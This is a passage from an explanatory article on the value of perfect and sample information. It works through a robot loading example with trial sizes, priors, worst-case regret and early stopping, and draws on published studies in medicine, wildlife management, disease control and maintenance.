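|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loading | 0.6 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Careful loading | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Better of the two | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Without more information, the engineer should choose careful loading, at 2 minutes per part. An engineer who knew q could choose the better method in each case and would pay 1.3 minutes on average. The difference, 0.7 minutes per part, is the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI). A trial gives only a number of jams k, from which the engineer can update the two probabilities. The gain from choosing after such a trial is the *expected value of sample information* (EVSI). If c(a, q) is the cost of action a at failure rate q, and E stands for an average over what the engineer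 does not know, then

```
EVPI  =  min over a of E[ c(a, q) ]  −  E[ min over a of c(a, q) ]
EVSI  =  min over a of E[ c(a, q) ]  −  E[ min over a of E[ c(a, q) | k ] ]
```

Suppose the robot loads 100 parts directly as a trial. By Bayes' rule, the engineer should then choose direct loading if there were at most three jams. This gives the wrong choice 1.8 per cent of the time if q is 1 per cent, and 0.8 per cent of the time if q is 10 per cent. A correct switch to direct loading saves 1.4 minutes per part and a wrong one loses 4, so the EVSI is

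```
0.5 · 0.982 · 1.4  −  0.5 · 0.008 · 4  ≈  0.67 minutes per part
```

The trial itself costs 330 minutes on average, compared with 200 for loading the same parts carefully. The extra 130 minutes pay off after about 194 further parts. Other trial sizes give:

| Direct loads in the trial | Extra cost (minutes) | Most jams for choosing direct loading | Saving per later part (minutes) | Later parts needed to break even |
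|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 | 0 | 0.33 | 79 |
| 50 | 65 | 1 | 0.57 | 114 |
| 100 | 130 | 3 | 0.67 | 194 |
| 200 | 260 | 7 | 0.70 | 372 |

Shorter trials make up their lost time sooner but lead to more wrong choices. If the factory has 1,000 parts to load in all, the best fixed-length trial is about 75 loads and saves a little over eight hours, after subtracting the time lost to the trial.

### How the answer depends on the prior

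The engineer's initial probabilities for the two rates are called a *prior*. Changing them changes the value of the same 100-load trial considerably:

| Prior probability that q = 1% | Choice without a trial | EVPI (minutes per part) | Extra cost of the trial (minutes) | Later parts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | careful | 0.28 | 292 | about 1,160 |
| 50% | careful | 0.70 | 130 | about 194 |
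| 90% | direct | 0.40 | none | none |

With a prior of 90 per cent, the robot loads directly anyway, so the engineer only has to count the jams. With either of the other priors, it loads carefully and never collects the data that could correct the estimate.

Perfect information saves the most time on average, about 1.04 minutes per part, when the prior probability of the low rate is 74 per cent. At that prior, the two methods take the same time on average, so the engineer has the least basis for choosing between them.

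If the engineer instead thinks that q is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10 per cent, the EVPI is 0.33 minutes, less than half the figure for the two-value prior. It is lower because many of the possible rates are close to 1/30, where a wrong choice adds little to the expected time.

Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, analyse the same kind of choice in medicine, including the case where doctors know how well one treatment works but not the other. They show that for a prior spread over a range of values, the best trial size grows with the square root of the number of patients the result will affect. In one of their examples, with 100 patients in all, the best trial has 9. If q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 per cent, their formula gives a trial of roughly 85 direct loads for 1,000 parts and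 270 for 10,000. If q can only be 1 or 10 per cent, the best trial grows more slowly, from about 75 loads to about 150, because each extra load makes confusing the two rates much less likely.

### When data cannot change the decision

According to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, free evidence never lowers the expected result of a decision, and raises it only if the evidence might change the choice. Bradley and Steele (2016) explain in *Can free evidence be bad?* that someone who decides without the evidence has to choose one action for all the possible findings, while someone who sees the evidence first can choose the best action for each finding, and so does at least as well on average. If the same action is best whatever the finding, the evidence doesn't improve the expected result.

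First, measuring q would not save any time if one action is best for every plausible rate, even if the uncertainty is large. For example, careful loading is always better if the engineer is sure that q lies between 5 and 15 per cent, and direct loading is always better if the engineer is sure that q is below 3 per cent.

*Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* (Shea, Tildesley and colleagues, 2014) describes a case in which the value of information depends on how many vaccine doses can be given a day. Health officials have to choose an age limit for a measles vaccination campaign without knowing how many older children are susceptible. If they can give only a few doses a day, they should vaccinate just the under-fives, because a broader campaign would take too long even if many older children needed it. Finding out how many are susceptible is then worth little. It is worth most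 at about 35,000 doses a day, where it would prevent around 10,000 cases, or 12 per cent.

A trial can also be too small to affect the decision, even when perfect information would be valuable. With equal prior probabilities, eleven direct loads without a jam raise the probability of the low rate to 74.05 per cent, but the engineer needs 74.07 per cent to switch. No result of an eleven-load trial can therefore change the decision, so its EVSI is zero. A trial needs at least twelve loads to be able to change the decision.

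Second, a safety rule may already forbid the action. Careful loading is then the only option, so the minimum over actions is the same before and after the trial, and both EVPI and EVSI are zero. But if the rule allows jams below a stated rate, the engineer needs to know the actual jam rate.

Third, the rate may change before anyone can use the data. Suppose a new supplier may take over after the 100-load trial, in which case q is again 1 or 10 per cent with equal probability, regardless of the trial's result. If the chance of a new supplier is above 51 per cent, even a trial without too many jams leaves the low rate too improbable to justify direct loading. The trial still provides some information about q, but not enough to change the choice. If the current supplier is certain to stay for a while, the trial is worthwhile only if that period covers more than 194 parts.

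Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, study the value of observing something that changes over time. In their example, a navy searches one sector a day for a submarine and has to name its position on a set date. If the submarine's position each day is independent of the day before, earlier searches do not help. If the submarine moves from day to day by fixed probabilities and starts from its long-run distribution, a longer search never lowers the chance of success, but the benefit of extra days shrinks quickly. From other starting points, a longer search can lower the chance of success. The extra observations do no harm, but a longer search also postpones the decision, and by then the submarine's position may be harder to predict.

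### Values in published studies

The loading robot makes one choice and keeps to it. In an MDP, an unknown probability can affect a sequence of decisions, so the value of information is the difference between two expected totals. To calculate it, Williams and Johnson (2015), in *Value of information in natural resource management*, assign each candidate model of the system a probability and update it by Bayes' rule as observations come in. They solve the Bellman equation for each model, average the results and subtract the best value managers can achieve without knowing which model is right.

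One example is the hunting of pink-footed geese that breed in Svalbard. Managers want as large a harvest as possible while keeping the population near 60,000. They have nine models, which combine three accounts of survival with three of reproduction. Knowing the right model would improve the result by 3.0 per cent. Knowing only the right account of survival would improve it by 2.2 per cent, and knowing only the right account of reproduction would improve it by 0.1 per cent, so research money should go to survival. The 3.0 per cent may be slightly too high, because the calculation assumes that managers who start without the right model do not plan to learn it.

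Shea and colleagues also calculated the value of information for foot-and-mouth disease, which led to the culling of about 7 million animals in Britain in 2001. Their model compares four culling strategies under three assumptions about how far the infection spreads. Two of the strategies matter for the result. One culls infected farms and those with dangerous contacts, and the other adds all neighbouring farms. The expected losses in millions of pounds are:

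| Spread of infection | Dangerous contacts | Neighbouring farms as well |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly short distances | 55.1 | 81.7 |
| As in 2001 | 1,901.3 | 1,162.2 |
| More long distances | 221.1 | about 378 |

(The article repeats 221.1 for the last entry, but its averages imply about 378.) If the three assumptions are equally likely, the broader cull is the better choice, and knowing the right assumption in advance would save £61.2 million, or 11.3 per cent. If the 2001 pattern has a probability of one half, that knowledge would save £45.9 million, or 6.6 per cent.

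But nobody is likely to know the pattern before an outbreak. If officials learn it after a month and can then change strategy, they save £20.1 million with equal probabilities but only £0.78 million with the other prior. Most of the value of knowing the pattern is lost in that first month. With equal probabilities, being able to learn the pattern later also changes the best first step from the broader cull to the narrower one.

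The figures are larger in maintenance. In *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments*, Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi (2019) modelled a system of three components that wear out. Always knowing the components' condition would reduce costs by about 25 per cent compared with never inspecting them. Permanent free monitoring would save 3 to 11 per cent compared with the best schedule of paid inspections, depending on the accuracy of the monitoring and the inspections. For a corroding port deck it would save about 7 per cent, so the owner should pay no more than that for a monitoring system.

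Those savings come from observing the state. Andriotis and colleagues assume that the engineers already know the probabilities of deterioration, so their results do not show how much measuring those probabilities is worth. The goose and cattle studies are closer to the loading problem, and their figures of 3 to 11 per cent are well below the 35 per cent that the invented robot would save with perfect information.

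Andriotis and colleagues also give a case in which better information raises the expected cost. They used a fixed rule of repairing a component whenever it appears to be in the worst of three conditions. The expected cost was 665.09 with observations that were 96 per cent accurate and 665.94 with perfect observations. The difference is tiny, though larger than the margin of error. False alarms probably led to some early repairs that were worth making. Good's theorem does not apply, because it assumes that the decision-maker uses the evidence in the best way.

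### The calculation needs a prior

The calculation requires the engineer to say how likely each value of q is, so an engineer who does not know q may object that it replaces one unknown number with another. Manski and Tetenov raise this objection for medical trials in *Sufficient Trial Size to Inform Clinical Practice*. They find the Bayesian approach compelling where a credible prior exists, but note that people rarely agree on one. The loading example supports their concern, since changing the prior from 50 to 20 per cent raises the break-even point from 194 parts to about 1,160.

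The engineer can choose the trial size by *worst-case regret*, which needs no prior over q. The regret of a choice is how much worse it is than the best choice for the true q. Suppose the engineer runs 100 trial loads and chooses direct loading if at most three jam. For each q, the expected regret is the chance of the wrong choice times the extra minutes it adds per part. Over all q from 0 to 1, the highest value is 0.26 minutes per later part, when q is about 5 per cent. Without a trial, the regret could be as high as 2 minutes per part for careful loading and 58 for direct loading.

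*Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019) applies this method to a skin cancer trial that compared lymph node surgery with regular scans. The investigators had used a standard statistical test to set the number of patients, and assigned about 970 to each treatment. The article calculates an acceptable regret by multiplying the smallest difference in survival they considered important, 5 percentage points, by the chance of missing it that they had accepted, 17 per cent. With this limit, 244 patients per treatment would have been enough.

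The method does not need a prior, but someone still has to choose the acceptable regret. It also does not weigh the time the trial takes against the number of later decisions. If q were 50 per cent, a full trial of 100 direct loads would take 2,800 minutes longer than careful loading, and an engineer with no prior could not rule this out.

Another reply is to repeat the calculation for a range of priors. With 2,000 parts remaining after the trial, a 100-load trial is worth running if the prior probability of the low rate is at least 20 per cent. Engineers whose priors differ within this range can therefore still agree to run it. An engineer who gives the low rate a 10 per cent chance would need about 2,840 remaining parts to justify the trial, so would not run it with 2,000.

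A decision-maker who has a range of priors and always assumes the worst will sometimes even pay to avoid free information. In an example from Bradley and Steele, two urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in all, but nobody knows how the colors are divided. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. The chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1 on average. Once the decision-maker learns which urn was selected, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so they would assume the worst, refuse the bet and get 0. They would therefore pay not to learn which urn it is. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, under which people may pay to avoid free evidence but never have to.

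### Learning while operating

The robot can end the trial and switch to careful loading at the fourth jam, because the engineer will then choose that method whatever happens in the remaining loads. If q is 10 per cent, the fourth jam comes after 40 loads on average, which reduces the extra time from 400 minutes to 160. If q is 1 per cent, the trial nearly always runs to the end and saves about 139 minutes, because direct loading is the better method at that rate. With equal priors, the average extra time falls from 130 minutes to about 10, and the trial makes up for it after 15 further parts instead of 194.

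Stopping early also weakens the objection about priors, because the trial never includes more than four jams, which keeps the time lost under 240 minutes whatever q is. The prior still affects whether the trial is worthwhile, but a bad prior can no longer lead to a trial that loses much more time than that.

With equal priors, careful loading is better for the next part, so a robot that considers only the next part never starts the trial. To choose the trial, a planner has to include the benefit of what the robot will learn in the value of the first direct load. It can do this by adding the probabilities of the candidate rates to the state, as Williams and Johnson do, but the number of states then grows quickly.

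Simpler rules may be good enough when ordinary operation supplies the data. *Condition-Based Production for Stochastically Deteriorating Systems* (2023) considers machines that wear out at different, unknown rates and can run faster or slower. Its policy estimates each machine's rate while the machine runs, and in simulations it did nearly as well as a policy given the true rates from the start. Every machine wears visibly at any speed, so the estimate improves whatever the policy does, whereas careful loading gives no information about jams.

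Engineers who always replace a part before it can fail also learn little about how long it would have lasted. De Jonge, Dijkstra and Romeijnders (2015), in *Cost benefits of postponing time-based maintenance under lifetime distribution uncertainty*, therefore examine the benefits of initially postponing maintenance. This causes more breakdowns at first, but engineers can use what they learn to schedule later maintenance better.

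### Trials of dangerous outcomes

Deliberately allowing jams is reasonable if a jam only costs money. With equal priors, the full trial leads to 5.5 jams on average, and the version that stops at the fourth jam still leads to about 2.5. If a jam can injure the operator, few people would accept that many to save 0.7 minutes per part, and in many workplaces running the trial would be illegal.

Counting an injury as a very long delay does not solve the problem. If a jam counts as 60,000 minutes instead of 60, direct loading is better only when q is below 1 in 30,000. By the rule for actions that have never failed, showing that the rate is this low would take about 90,000 direct loads without a jam. More harmful outcomes require more trials to show that the action is acceptable, and they also make it less acceptable to run those trials.

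Engineers can sometimes estimate how often a dangerous event will happen by separately measuring events that are harmless on their own. For example, they could count a machine's jams with a guard closed around it, and separately record how often someone's hand is inside during normal work. If the machine jams on 1 per cent of loads and a hand is inside on one load in 500, both happen on one load in 50,000, provided that they are independent. They may well not be independent, because people tend to reach into a machine when it jams.
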